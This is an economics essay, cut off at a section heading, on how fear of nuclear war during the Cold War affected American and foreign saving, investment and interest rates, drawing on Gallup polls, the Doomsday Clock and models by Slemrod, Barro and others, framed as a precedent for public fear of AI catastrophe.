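# How households and firms behaved under the threat of nuclear war, and what it suggests about fear of AI catastrophe

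## How many people expected nuclear war, and when

From the late 1940s to the end of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy each other's cities, and more than once they came close to using them. Through most of the Cold War, pollsters asked ordinary people whether another world war was coming. Large shares said yes, and in some years a majority did. Economists, psychologists and demographers have since studied whether that belief affected how much people saved, whether they sold shares or built shelters, and whether they had children. Some AI researchers now publicly predict that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. If many people come to believe them, the Cold War is the nearest thing to a precedent for how households and firms might respond.

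To study how people behaved under the threat of nuclear war, we need to know how many of them expected war. Polls measured this as the share of respondents who said a world war or nuclear war was likely within a stated number of years, but the data have gaps and the questions changed over time.

### Korea, Berlin, Cuba

The longest series of answers comes from the American polling firm Gallup, which asked national samples whether the country would be in another world war within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) gives the results for 1950 to 1965. The table shows some of them beside the Doomsday Clock, the "minutes to midnight" that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes as its judgement of the danger (fewer minutes mean more danger). The Clock figures are yearly averages from *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*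 (Slemrod 1982).

| Gallup reading | Expect world war within 5 years (%) | Don't know (%) | Clock, average for the year (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65 | 15 | 3.0 |
| March 1951 | 76 | 8 | 3.0 |
| December 1952 | 54 | 20 | 3.0 |
| December 1954 | 50 | 19 | 2.0 |
| April 1957 | 35 | 17 | 2.0 |
| August 1959 | 19 | 25 | 2.0 |
| July 1960 | 47 | 15 | 7.0 |
| September 1961 | 53 | 13 | 7.0 |
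| April 1963 | 24 | 18 | 8.25 |
| June 1965 | 34 | 12 | 12.0 |

Expectations of war first peaked during the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American troops were fighting Chinese troops by the end of the year. In March 1951, 76% of Americans expected a world war within five years, the highest figure in the series. In July 1951, only 26% expected one within twelve months. Expectations of war then fell unevenly to 19% in August 1959.

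In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and between May and July the reading rose from 34% to 47%. It fell to 32% by March 1961, then peaked at 53% that September, a month after East Germany began to wall off West Berlin.

No national survey measured how many people expected war during the Cuban missile crisis, which people remember as the peak of the fear. The crisis became public on 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet government agreed to remove them on 28 October. Smith thinks fear probably peaked that week. The nearest evidence comes from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey institute at the University of Chicago, which re-interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November. Of these, 38% expected a war within the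 next few years. The crisis had lowered the chances of war with Russia according to 45%, and raised them according to 28%. The survey is weak evidence about the worst of the crisis, because all but one of the interviewing days fell on or after the day of the settlement. By April 1963, the share of people expecting war within five years was down to 24%, and only 5% expected a world war within a year, the lowest such reading of the two decades.

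The Korean peak lasted for years, so any effects on behaviour could show up in annual statistics. Any effects of the Cuban peak would be harder to detect there because it lasted only about a week.

### 1979 to 1984, and the view from other countries

The last peak is harder to compare with the earlier ones because pollsters were asking different questions by then. It began around the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The French defence analyst Lellouche described Europeans as entering the 1980s with a concern for peace on their continent that they had not felt since the early Cold War, and the French president and the Pope spoke publicly of the risk of a new world war. In December 1981 an Associated Press/NBC News poll found that 76% of Americans thought war likely. Slemrod, who cites the poll, gives the horizon as "a few years" in one place and five years in another, and describes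 the answers as being about "war", not world war, so this figure should not be compared directly with the 76% of 1951.

Gallup's ten-year question is a better guide. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, compared with 29% in 1989. The 1983 figure followed an autumn of unusual publicity about nuclear war. Powell's master's thesis on nuclear anxiety in those months describes the astronomer Carl Sagan's media campaign for the theory of nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities would chill the planet) and the publicity around *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Expectations of war stayed high after that autumn. The American figure was still 49% in 1986, and most of the decline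 came in the last years of the decade.

The 1986 figure comes from a survey that Gallup's affiliates ran in 33 countries, asking people to rate the chances of a world war within ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1988) lists the share in each country who put the chance at 50% or more. The share was highest in the United States and among black South Africans, at 49% each, followed by Ecuador (45%) and Chile (43%). It was 20% in Britain, 18% in West Germany, 15% in Japan and 14% in the Netherlands. People closer to the likely battlefield were not more likely to expect a war. West Germans, who had the two alliances' armies facing each other across their border, were less than half as likely as Chileans to expect one.

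Some of that spread may come from differences in language. Slemrod warns that "world war" is hard to translate precisely and does not necessarily mean a nuclear exchange in every country. Some may also come from how people with no opinion were counted. Slemrod's averages for 1981 to 1984 exclude them and put Japan at 38% and the United States at 54.5%. The 1986 list appears to include them, which would exaggerate Japan's fall to 15%.

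Fear of a world war fell quickly in Western Europe during the 1980s. The Commission of the European Communities' *Eurobarometer* (1988), a survey of the twelve member states, found that one citizen in fourteen thought a world war within ten years was probable or certain. The share who saw little or no danger had risen by 35 percentage points since 1980. "Probable or certain" is a stricter test than "50% or more" because it excludes everyone who chose the middle of the scale. That group is large, and its answers are ambiguous, since a 5 out of 10 can mean that a person thinks the chance is even or has no idea.

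### What the questions measured

Wording affects the American series too. In most of its polls up to the end of 1954, Gallup asked whether the United States "will find itself in another world war". In April 1957 it asked for people's "best guess", after a preamble about everybody hoping for peace. From late 1957 it asked whether the country was "likely to get into" one. The question therefore changed twice as the figure fell from 50% in 1954 to 34% in November 1957, and nobody can tell how much of that fall reflects a change in opinion. Gallup used the same wording throughout the later fall to 19% and the rise to 53%, so those changes are more reliable.

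Between August and October 1959, the share of poll respondents expecting war rose from 19% to 31%, and the share answering "don't know" rose from 25% to 37%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting war nearly doubled, from 25% to 49%. The main event of those two months was a friendly visit to America by the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, so the jump looks more like a quirk of the polling than a real increase in fear.

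Answers also depend on the time horizon. Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) reported that 58% of Americans expected another world war by 2050. In a more recent YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said the country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. This is probably partly because fear has returned to roughly its mid-1980s level, and partly because a large minority will say yes to this kind of question in most years. A high percentage on its own is therefore weak evidence of alarm, and changes in the answers to an identically worded question are more informative.

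### War, nuclear war, and one's own death

People can expect a world war without expecting to die in it. Expecting to die in a nuclear war involves at least three beliefs: that war will come, that the two sides will use nuclear weapons, and that one will be among the dead.

Americans' answers about whether a war would be nuclear hardly changed. The psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found that since 1946 between 63% and 79% of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear. Slemrod concluded that between a quarter and a half of Americans in the 1950s and 1960s plausibly thought a nuclear war likely within five years. He multiplied the share of people with an opinion who expected war within five years, which he put at 40 to 65%, by the share who expected the hydrogen bomb to be used against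 America if war came, which he put at 60 to 75%. This assumes that people who expected war were as likely as others to expect the bomb to be used. His range for the share expecting war is also too narrow, because in Smith's series that share ran from 25% of people with an opinion in August 1959 to 83% in March 1951.

Americans did become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. Fiske reports that the share who rated their own chances as "poor" rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would stop an atomic attack entirely or at least prevent heavy damage; by the 1980s people no longer believed this. The figure economists quote most is from early 1963, when 89% put their chances of survival at 50-50 or less. That number includes everyone who answered "50-50", so it does not mean that nine in ten expected to die.

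*No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021) describes a NORC survey from December 1963 in which Americans chose among statements about the outcome of a nuclear war. The statements ranged from Americans "mak[ing] the best of the situation", through enough people surviving "to pick up the pieces" and rebuild, to the end of civilisation or of all life. A majority chose statements in which the United States could recover. So a typical American of 1963 may have thought that a nuclear war would quite possibly kill him, but that the country, with its property and its laws, would still be there afterwards. Whether such a person should save more or less depends on how likely each outcome is. If he and any heirs die, his savings are worth nothing to him, but if he survives and is poorer, he needs them.

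Fear of nuclear weapons was different from expecting a war. In 1959 radioactive strontium-90 from bomb tests turned up in American wheat and milk, and the historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), describes a full-blown fallout scare. But people were afraid of the tests rather than an attack, and expectation of war was at its lowest that year.

### The Doomsday Clock

Because no pollster asked the same question throughout the Cold War, some researchers use the Doomsday Clock instead, mainly to explain national saving rates. In Slemrod's account, which ends in 1981, the *Bulletin*'s editorial board set the Clock's hands according to its own view of the danger of nuclear war. The Clock began at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. The board moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and to two in 1953, after both powers had developed the hydrogen bomb.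 It moved the hands back for arms-control treaties, reaching twelve minutes in 1963, after the partial test ban, and again in 1972. In January 1981 it moved them forward to four. The board moved the hands ten times in those 34 years. Slemrod thought it preferred rare, large moves for publicity, and that the Clock therefore lagged behind events.

He also expected the Clock to be "highly correlated" with what the public thought, but the two match poorly in the years with data for both. While the Clock stood at two minutes to midnight, from 1954 to 1959, the share of Americans expecting war fell from 50% to 19%. The board then moved the hands back to seven minutes, and within two years the share expecting war was 53%. The Clock's average for 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, is the same seven minutes as for 1960 and 1961. More Americans expected a world war in 1965, when the Clock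 was at its safest, than in August 1959, when it was at its most dangerous. The most likely reason is that the board was watching arsenals and treaties while the public was watching crises. A correlation between the Clock and people's behaviour may still be real, but it can't be treated simply as the effect of public fear.

### From a survey answer to a yearly risk

Economic models do not run on answers like "50% within ten years". They need a hazard rate, the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The conversion is short. Suppose the hazard rate $h$ is the same every year. To reach the end of $T$ years without a war, a person has to get through each year in turn, which has probability $(1-h)^T$. If $P$ is the chance of war within the period, then

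$$(1-h)^T = 1-P, \qquad h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

A 50% chance of war over ten years corresponds to $h = 1 - 0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.067$, or about 6.7% a year. Dividing 50 by 10 gives 5%, which is too low because each later year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed without war. A 50% chance over five years would be 12.9% a year.

The formula applies to one person's probability, not to the share of a population that says yes. In 1983, though, Gallup found that 52% put the chance of a world war at 50% or more, so the median American's hazard rate was at least 6.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a world war for thirty years, the length of a mortgage, is one in eight.

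People probably did not have a fixed annual probability of war in mind. In a Pittsburgh survey published in 1983, which Fiske cites, respondents on average gave a one-third chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes, which is about 1% a year over forty remaining years. The 50% chance of world war within ten years implies a much higher annual rate, partly because it covers all world wars, not just nuclear ones, and partly because the other survey covered only Pittsburgh. But if seven in ten world wars went nuclear, the 50% would still become a 35% chance of nuclear war over ten years, or 4.2% a year. People seem to have given moderate-sounding probabilities whatever period they were asked about, so the implied annual rate depended largely on the length of that period.

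A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is lower than the chance of the war itself. If someone put the chance of war within ten years at 50%, the chance that it would turn nuclear at 70%, and his own chance of dying if it did at 50%, those estimates would imply a 17.5% chance of dying that way within the decade, or 1.9% a year.

Finer made the most careful attempt to turn the older yes-or-no answers into probabilities. He assumed that a person who calls nuclear war "likely" gives it at least a 50% chance. He also allowed for a block of people who give it almost no chance, because in the NORC survey of December 1963 a third of college graduates had chosen 0 or 1 out of 10 for the next five years. He inferred from the polls that 9% of investors in calm periods, and 19% in tense ones, thought a nuclear war likely within five years. He then fitted a distribution to those shares and took its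 median, which gave a 15% chance over five years in calm periods and 25% in tense ones, or 3.2% and 5.6% a year. Both estimates depend on his assumption about the word "likely". If people used it for anything above one chance in three, the same answers would give lower rates.

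## What economic theory predicts when people fear annihilation

A person who fears nuclear war has a reason to save less if he expects annihilation, in which he and any heirs die, and a reason to save more if he expects a survivable catastrophe that leaves him living in poorer conditions. Theory also predicts opposite effects on interest rates in the two cases, and a nuclear war could have turned out either way.

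### Discounting for the chance of being dead

The standard model of saving by people who may die comes from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. A person in this model multiplies the utility (roughly, satisfaction) of consumption at each future date by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. With a constant hazard rate $h$, that probability is $(1-h)^t$ after $t$ years, and the person plans consumption $c_t$ to maximise

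$$\sum_t \beta^t (1-h)^t\, u(c_t).$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, the weight people put on next year's utility relative to this year's if they are sure to survive. The hazard rate $h$ appears only in the product $\beta(1-h)$, so it affects a person's plans in the same way as extra impatience. With no risk of nuclear war, someone with a $\beta$ of 0.99 gives utility thirty years away a weight of 0.74. If he has a 1.9% chance each year of dying in a nuclear war, the weight falls to 0.42.

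This effect can disappear for ordinary death. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) showed that people who can buy fairly priced annuities and life insurance have no reason to discount the future for the risk of dying. Suppose a hundred people each put $100 into a fund for a year, and one of them dies. The 99 survivors share the $10,000 and get $101.01 each. The extra $1.01 exactly compensates them for the risk of dying before they could collect.

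Nobody can set up such a fund against annihilation. If there is a 1% chance that all hundred members die together, in the other 99% of cases a hundred survivors share $10,000, and each gets back only what he put in. Slemrod, who applied the model to nuclear war in 1982, therefore assumed that no insurance or annuity covers death in a nuclear war. That assumption is safe, and his conclusion that fear lowers saving depends on it.

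### A worked example

Slemrod quantified the effect by dividing life into two periods of about thirty years each. A person has lifetime resources worth $W$ today, and 80% of them arrive in the first period. Savings double by the second period, a return of about 2.3% a year. The discount factor over the thirty years is 0.75, which is a discount rate of about 1% a year. At the end of the first period, a nuclear war kills the person with probability $p$.

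The simplest case is log utility, where each extra 1% of consumption adds the same satisfaction whether a person is rich or poor. He then chooses first-period consumption $C_1$ to maximise

$$\ln C_1 + 0.75\,(1-p)\ln C_2, \qquad C_2 = 2\,(W-C_1).$$

At the best choice, a dollar moved between the periods makes no difference to expected utility. That gives

$$C_1 = \frac{W}{1+0.75\,(1-p)}.$$

A consumer receives 80% of his lifetime resources, $W$, in the first period. With no risk of war, he consumes $W/1.75$, or 57.1% of $W$, in that period and saves 22.9% of $W$, which is 28.6% of his first-period income. With a 10% risk of war, he consumes $W/1.675$, or 59.7% of $W$, and the share of first-period income he saves falls to 25.4%.

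How far saving falls depends on people's willingness to shift consumption over time. Economists measure this willingness by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which people raise later consumption relative to earlier consumption when the reward for waiting rises by 1%. Log utility has an elasticity of 1. For an elasticity $\sigma$, the person sets $C_2/C_1 = [0.75\,(1-p)\times 2]^{\sigma}$. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, he wants steady consumption, so the risk of war hardly changes his plan. The table gives the share of first-period income saved.

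| Elasticity | No risk (%) | 5% risk (%) | 10% risk (%) | 20% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 28.6 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| 0.2 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 |

These are exact solutions. Slemrod's table uses a linear approximation that makes the falls 20 to 30% too large for the two lower elasticities, and it misprints 0.0076 as 0.076. He used the table to check whether his estimate from national statistics, a fall of 1.7 percentage points, was plausible. A fall that large is plausible mainly for people with an elasticity of 0.5 or more.

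The risks in the table are much smaller than the risks people reported to pollsters. A 10% risk over thirty years is 0.35% a year. At 1.9% a year, the thirty-year risk is 44%, and the saving ratio falls from 28.6% to 12.1% with log utility, or from 18.9% to 15.7% with an elasticity of 0.2. If most Americans had thought the risk was that high and expected a nuclear war to mean annihilation, the drop in saving should have been obvious, even allowing for retired people, whom the example leaves out.

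Slemrod also cited the economist Jerry Hausman's finding that households choose energy-using appliances as if they discounted the future at about 20% a year. He thought such a high rate was consistent with fear of war. But even a 50% chance of world war within ten years implies a yearly risk of only 6.7%, which would explain about a third of the discount rate, so most of it must have another source.

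### Factories and training

The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to build something. Suppose a project pays $R$ at the end of each year for $N$ years, and a nuclear war would destroy it. At an interest rate $r$, its expected present value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} R\left(\frac{1-h}{1+r}\right)^{t}.$$

Suppose a machine lasts three years, a plant lasts thirty, and each costs $100. The machine earns $40.39 a year and the plant $7.16, so at a 5% interest rate with no risk of war, each is worth $110. The table uses the hazard rates that Finer inferred from polls for calm and tense periods of the Cold War.

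| Value of a $100 project | No hazard | 3.2% a year | 5.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year machine | $110 | $103 | $98 |
| Thirty-year plant | $110 | $77 | $61 |

At 3.2%, the firm should still buy the machine but not build the plant. Fear of annihilation should therefore change the mix of investment before it changes the total, because firms give up long-lived projects first.

Education is also a long-lived investment, and insurance can't protect it. In Barro and Friedman's model, which has no interest rate, people buy training until one more dollar of it adds only $1/\ell$ dollars to yearly income, where $\ell$ is the number of years they expect to live. Someone who would otherwise live another forty years can expect only about 28 if he faces a 1.9% yearly risk of death. That risk raises the extra income he needs from a $40,000 course to make it worth taking from $1,000 a year to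 about $1,450.

### When people expect to survive

In Slemrod's example, nobody survives the war. Suppose instead that the person survives with his savings intact but loses his second-period income. He would have only his savings to live on, so each dollar saved would be worth much more to him. With log utility and a 10% risk of this kind of war, he saves 31.0% of his first-period income, compared with 28.6% with no risk of war and 25.4% with the same risk of a war that would kill him.

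If he instead has an even chance of dying in the war or surviving it without an income, he saves 28.4%, almost the same as if there were no danger. Raising the risk of war from 10% to 40% lowers the figure only to 27.9%. For Americans who thought their odds of surviving were even, this version of the model predicts almost no change in saving, however likely they thought war was. So if a survey finds that frightened people save as much as everyone else, they may still be acting on their fear, with two motives that cancel out.

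The war might destroy savings as well as income. That makes saving less useful, but it also makes whatever remains more valuable to survivors. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) showed, with a model in which a disaster wipes out part of the capital stock, that risk aversion determines which effect is larger. A higher chance of disaster raises the saving rate only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. At exactly 1, which is log utility, the effects cancel. With a coefficient of 2, a 10% risk of losing half of everything raises the saving ratio in Slemrod's example from 22.5% to 23.9%. The finance literature usually puts the coefficient between 2 and 4, so a higher risk of war should normally increase saving.

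People who expect to survive also have to decide what to save in, because past wars reduced the value of financial savings. Barro's *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (2005) reports that between 1943 and 1945 Italian government bills lost an average of 53% of their real value a year and French bills 22%, mostly through inflation. Shares did about as badly. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and human capital would keep their value better. A frightened household might therefore move its savings without changing the total.

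### Heirs, early retirement, shelters and debt

Many people save partly for their children, who can still use the money after the saver dies an ordinary death. Annihilation would kill the children too, so fear of it weakens this reason to save. Slemrod's model weights the satisfaction from a bequest by the chance that no war has come by the end of the saver's natural life, which makes bequests one of the most heavily discounted items in the plan. But saving for heirs still makes sense if a war would kill the parents and spare the children, as a couple in a city might expect if their grown children live in the country.

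In a footnote, Slemrod mentions two responses that could offset the fall in saving. People who doubt they will live to 65 may prefer to retire at 60, and would then need to save more while they work. They may also buy protection, such as a bomb shelter. This leaves them less money to save, but if the shelter works, it lowers their chance of death, which makes their remaining savings more valuable.

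People could spend a lot on protection. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person, more than a year's GDP per head. By that standard, anyone who feared nuclear war and thought a shelter would help should have been eager to buy one. Protection may also explain why the simple theory of precautionary saving fits other data badly. Aizenman, Cavallo and Noy (2015), in *Precautionary Strategies and Household Saving*, find that private saving tends to be lower, not higher, in riskier countries, and attribute this to the other ways people there guard against bad times.

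Someone who expects annihilation has a reason to borrow, since he can spend now and will have to repay only if the world survives. Slemrod's model lets people do this and die in debt. But real lenders limit credit, and a household with no savings that can't borrow more can't save less, however sure it is of the end. Fear of annihilation should therefore reduce saving most among people with money.

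### Why fear of annihilation should raise interest rates

Suppose everyone comes to expect annihilation with a hazard rate of 1.9%. At the old interest rate, they all want to spend more now and lend less. If the economy can't produce more at once, they can't all spend more, so the interest rate has to rise until they are content with their old spending plans. A dollar lent for a year used to bring back $1+r$. It now brings that back only if the world survives, so the new rate $r'$ must satisfy

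$$(1-h)(1+r') = 1+r.$$

Fear of annihilation should raise real interest rates by almost exactly the hazard rate, the yearly chance of annihilation that people expect. If that chance is about 2%, a real rate of 2% becomes about 4%. Lenders can't insure against annihilation, but they can charge more interest to compensate for the risk. Only loans that run through the dangerous years should become more expensive, so a crisis that people expect to end within weeks should hardly affect the rate on a thirty-year bond.

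If firms also want to borrow less, the interest rate rises by less, and it rises at all only if desired saving falls by more than desired investment. Slemrod concluded that fear of nuclear war lowers desired investment at any interest rate. That is right for a war that destroys factories but leaves lenders alive to demand repayment. In a true annihilation, however, factory owners would have gained nothing by buying government bonds instead, because the bonds would be worthless too. Barro makes this point about shares and safe assets, noting that the end of the world gives nobody a reason to switch from one to the other.

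So the threat of annihilation makes people less willing to save but does not change firms' willingness to invest at a given interest rate, and the interest rate rises. The higher rate then stops firms from building the thirty-year plant. Discounting its earnings at 8.5% with no hazard gives the same $77 as discounting them at 5% with a hazard of 3.2%. Applying both the higher rate and the hazard would count the risk twice.

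In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) find that expected extinction raises real interest rates in all the main types of asset-pricing model, including those where people can't fully insure their incomes and those where generations overlap. The result is about as robust as theory in this field gets, provided people really expect annihilation.

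### Nuclear war as a mixture

Barro put both kinds of disaster into one formula. Let $q$ be the yearly probability of the end of the world and $p$ now the yearly probability of a disaster that halves output but leaves property rights standing. The safe real interest rate is then approximately

$$r \approx \rho + \theta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 s^2 + q - p\,(2^{\theta}-1),$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount future utility, $\theta$ is risk aversion, and $g$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of economic growth in normal times. Barro sets $\theta$ at 3, so the last bracket equals 7. One extra percentage point of annihilation risk raises the interest rate by one point, while one extra point of survivable risk lowers it by about seven. In his main example, a 1% yearly chance of losing half of output cuts the safe rate from 9.3% to 2.6%.

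It follows that if a nuclear war would either end the world or halve output, fear of war raises the safe interest rate only when people think the chance that a war would end the world is at least seven in eight. Most Americans in the survey of December 1963 chose outcomes from which the country could recover. On those beliefs, fear of war should have lowered interest rates. The threshold depends on the assumptions, however. It falls to three in four if risk aversion is 2 instead of 3, or to about 58 percent if the lesser disaster costs a quarter of output instead of half.

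Barro also thinks governments would very likely default on their bills after a nuclear war, and investors demand a higher return on a bill that might not be repaid. He therefore calls the predicted effect on the bill rate ambiguous for an event like the Cuban missile crisis.

The economist Thomas Rietz argued in 1988 that fear of rare disasters explains why shares earn so much more than safe assets. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott replied that the perceived chance of nuclear war must have been higher before the missile crisis than after it, but real interest rates had not moved as Rietz's theory required. Barro defended Rietz's theory by arguing that they had confused survivable disasters with the end of the world. That seems right, but if fear of nuclear war can move the safe rate either way, we can't tell from the safe rate alone whether investors were afraid.

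If Barro's model is right, share prices, together with the safe interest rate, can tell an economist something about whether people's fear of annihilation or of survivable disaster was stronger. In the model, annihilation risk lowers the ratio of share prices to company earnings. Survivable risk raises it when risk aversion is above 1, because people's wish to hold more wealth of every kind outweighs their dislike of risky assets. If annihilation risk rises by less than three times as much as survivable risk, the safe rate falls and share prices rise relative to earnings. If it rises by three to seven times as much, both fall. If it rises by more than seven times as much, the safe rate rises and share prices fall relative to earnings.

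Barro interprets the low real interest rates during most American wars as a sign that people feared survivable disasters had become more likely. The expected real return on Treasury bills was −1.0% in 1951, when expectations of world war peaked, and 2.8% in 1953. The pattern is suggestive, but the Korean War also brought mobilisation, inflation and price controls, which could have affected returns.

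Predictions from models of survivable catastrophe differ most on investment. *Disaster Risk and Business Cycles* (Gourio, 2010) finds that a higher chance of disaster makes investment collapse and causes a recession, while precautionary saving pushes safe interest rates down. *Disaster Risk and Preference Shifts in a New Keynesian Model* (Isoré and Szczerbowicz, 2015) shows that the standard version of this kind of model produces the recession only if the elasticity from Slemrod's table is above 1. In Barro's model, the elasticity is the reciprocal of risk aversion, so it is only a third.

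The table sets out the predicted effect of each kind of fear, with the conditions on which it depends.

| What people or markets change | Fear of annihilation | Fear of a survivable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Household saving | Falls | Rises if savings would survive; if they would not, rises only with risk aversion above 1 |
| Saving for heirs | Falls | Rises if heirs would survive in poverty |
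| Long-lived investment by firms | Falls, and by more than short-lived investment | Unclear; depends on the elasticity |
| Education and training | Falls | Unclear; skills may outlast other wealth |
| Spending on shelters | Rises only if people think shelters could save them | Rises if people think shelters work |
| Safe real interest rate | Rises by about the hazard rate | Falls, unless people expect governments to default |
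| Share prices relative to earnings | Fall | Rise if risk aversion is above 1 |
| Extra expected return on shares over safe assets | No change | Rises |

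## National saving rates and the fear of war

In theory, fear of war could either lower or raise saving. In the 1980s, several economists used national statistics to test whether Americans saved less in more dangerous years and whether countries where more people expected war saved less than others. Most found lower saving, but their estimates are fragile, and the largest is too big to be an effect of fear.

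### Thirty-two years of American saving

Slemrod began in 1982 with a standard equation for the private saving rate and added the threat of war to it:

$$s_t = a_0 + a_1 \ln y_t + a_2 \ln y_{t-1} + a_3 \ln w_t + a_4 \ln u_t + a_5 F_t + a_6 F_{t-1}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the private saving rate in year $t$, $y$ is real income per head, $w$ is real wealth per head, $u$ is the unemployment rate and $F$ is the threat of nuclear war. He fitted the equation to annual figures from 1948 to 1979.

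He tried four measures of the threat, all built on the Doomsday Clock. The first two were the Clock's average setting for the year and its average over five years, which smooths out the *Bulletin*'s large and infrequent moves. The Clock does not measure how destructive a war would be, so for the other two he converted each average into a level of danger and multiplied it by the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. He calculated the danger by subtracting the Clock's minutes to midnight from 17, an arbitrary number that makes war three times as likely at two minutes to midnight as at twelve.

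Using the clock's yearly setting, each extra minute to midnight is associated with a saving rate about 0.17 percentage points higher a year later. A move from twelve minutes to two is therefore associated with a rate 1.7 points lower, which is a large change for a rate that averaged 10.2% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Using the five-year average of the setting, the same move is associated with a rate 1.9 points lower.

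The measures that include the Soviet arsenal give much larger effects. With the arsenal at its 1979 size, a move from nine minutes to four is associated with a saving rate 3.9 points lower. These figures deserve little weight because the arsenal and American incomes both grew over the period, and a regression can easily give two rising series large opposite effects that cancel out. By 1979 the arsenal term lowers the predicted saving rate by about six points, and the equation fits only because rising income since the early 1950s raises the prediction by about eight. It is hard to tell whether either effect is real.

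Slemrod also tested the results by adding the share of adults aged 45 to 64, the tax rate on corporate capital income and the share of defence spending in national output to the equation. Three of the four estimates hardly changed, but the one based on the five-year average lost statistical significance. The errors in the two plain-Clock equations also ran in streaks, which usually means that the equation omits something that changes slowly. When he corrected for this, the estimates stayed about the same, though one was no longer significant at the usual 95% level.

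Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added an index of how much the press wrote about nuclear war, and again found a large and significant effect in every test. This result is useful support because newspapers respond to events that the Clock does not reflect. But they may also write more about nuclear war when governments are negotiating a treaty to prevent it.

### How much eight moves can show

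The *Bulletin* moved the Clock only eight times in Slemrod's sample. He argued that such a coarse measure probably understates the true effect. His 32 years also amount to only nine periods with a constant setting, and anything else that differed between those periods could explain the differences in saving.

*Aggregate U.S. Private Saving* (Hendershott and Peek, 1989) gives the official saving figures for each year, along with a corrected version. The corrected version counts net purchases of cars and other durable goods as saving, along with contributions to government pensions and social security, and it excludes the part of interest income that only makes up for inflation. The table averages these figures over years in which the Clock did not move.

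| Years | Clock (minutes) | Official private saving rate (%) | Corrected rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–52 | 3 | 10.4 | 17.9 |
| 1954–59 | 2 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 1960–62 | 7 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| 1964–67 | 12 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| 1968 | 7 | 11.3 | 19.1 |
| 1970–71 | 10 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| 1973 | 12 | 12.8 | 21.8 |
| 1975–79 | 9 | 10.9 | 19.4 |
| 1981–83 | 4 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 1984–85 | 3 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Slemrod's pattern is visible here, with saving highest when the Clock stood at twelve minutes. But after his eight Clock moves, counting the one in 1949, the official rate moved in the predicted direction five times, moved in the opposite direction twice (in 1960 and 1969) and did not change once. If each of the seven changes were equally likely to go either way, at least five would match the prediction almost a quarter of the time.

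The size of the effect also depends heavily on the mid-1960s. A straight line fitted to the official yearly figures for 1950 to 1979 shows the saving rate rising by 1.5 percentage points for every ten minutes the Clock moves away from midnight, close to Slemrod's estimate. Leaving out 1964 to 1967 reduces the rise to 0.9 points. Those years followed the partial test ban, but they were also part of a decade of exceptional income growth, which tends to raise saving.

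Slemrod was puzzled that people saved no more in the 1970s than in the 1950s, although the Clock was much further from midnight, and this was one reason he brought in the Soviet arsenal. The puzzle disappears in the corrected figures, where the saving rate is three to four percentage points higher in the late 1970s than in the late 1950s. But part of that rise comes from the adjustment for government pensions and social security, which adds two points to the saving rate in the early 1950s and seven in the 1980s. Frank de Leeuw, chief statistician of the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis, objected that Hendershott and Peek added social security contributions to saving without subtracting the benefits.

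Opinion polls fit Slemrod's explanation worse than the Clock does. If fear lowers saving, the saving rate should rise when fewer people expect war. The share of Americans expecting a world war within five years fell from 76% in March 1951 to 19% in August 1959, but the official private saving rate barely changed, from 10.7% in 1951 to 10.4% in 1959. In 1965, more people expected war than in 1959 (34%), yet the saving rate was higher, at 12.7%. Shortages and price controls during the Korean War may have kept saving up in 1951, so the comparison between 1951 and 1959 is imperfect.

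Slemrod's 1982 paper also forecast that the saving rate would fall by at least 0.8 points after the *Bulletin* moved the Clock from nine minutes to midnight in 1979 to four by January 1981. The rate fell by more, from 10.1% in 1979 to an average of 8.3% in 1981 to 1983. But much of the fall came from companies, whose retained profits collapsed in the recession of the early 1980s. The official household saving rate stayed near 7% until 1982 and dropped only in 1983. The corrected household rate did fall earlier, from nearly 15% in 1978 to below 12.5% in 1980 to 1982, so whether the forecast was right for households depends on the definition of saving.

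### Wealth, income and the Clock

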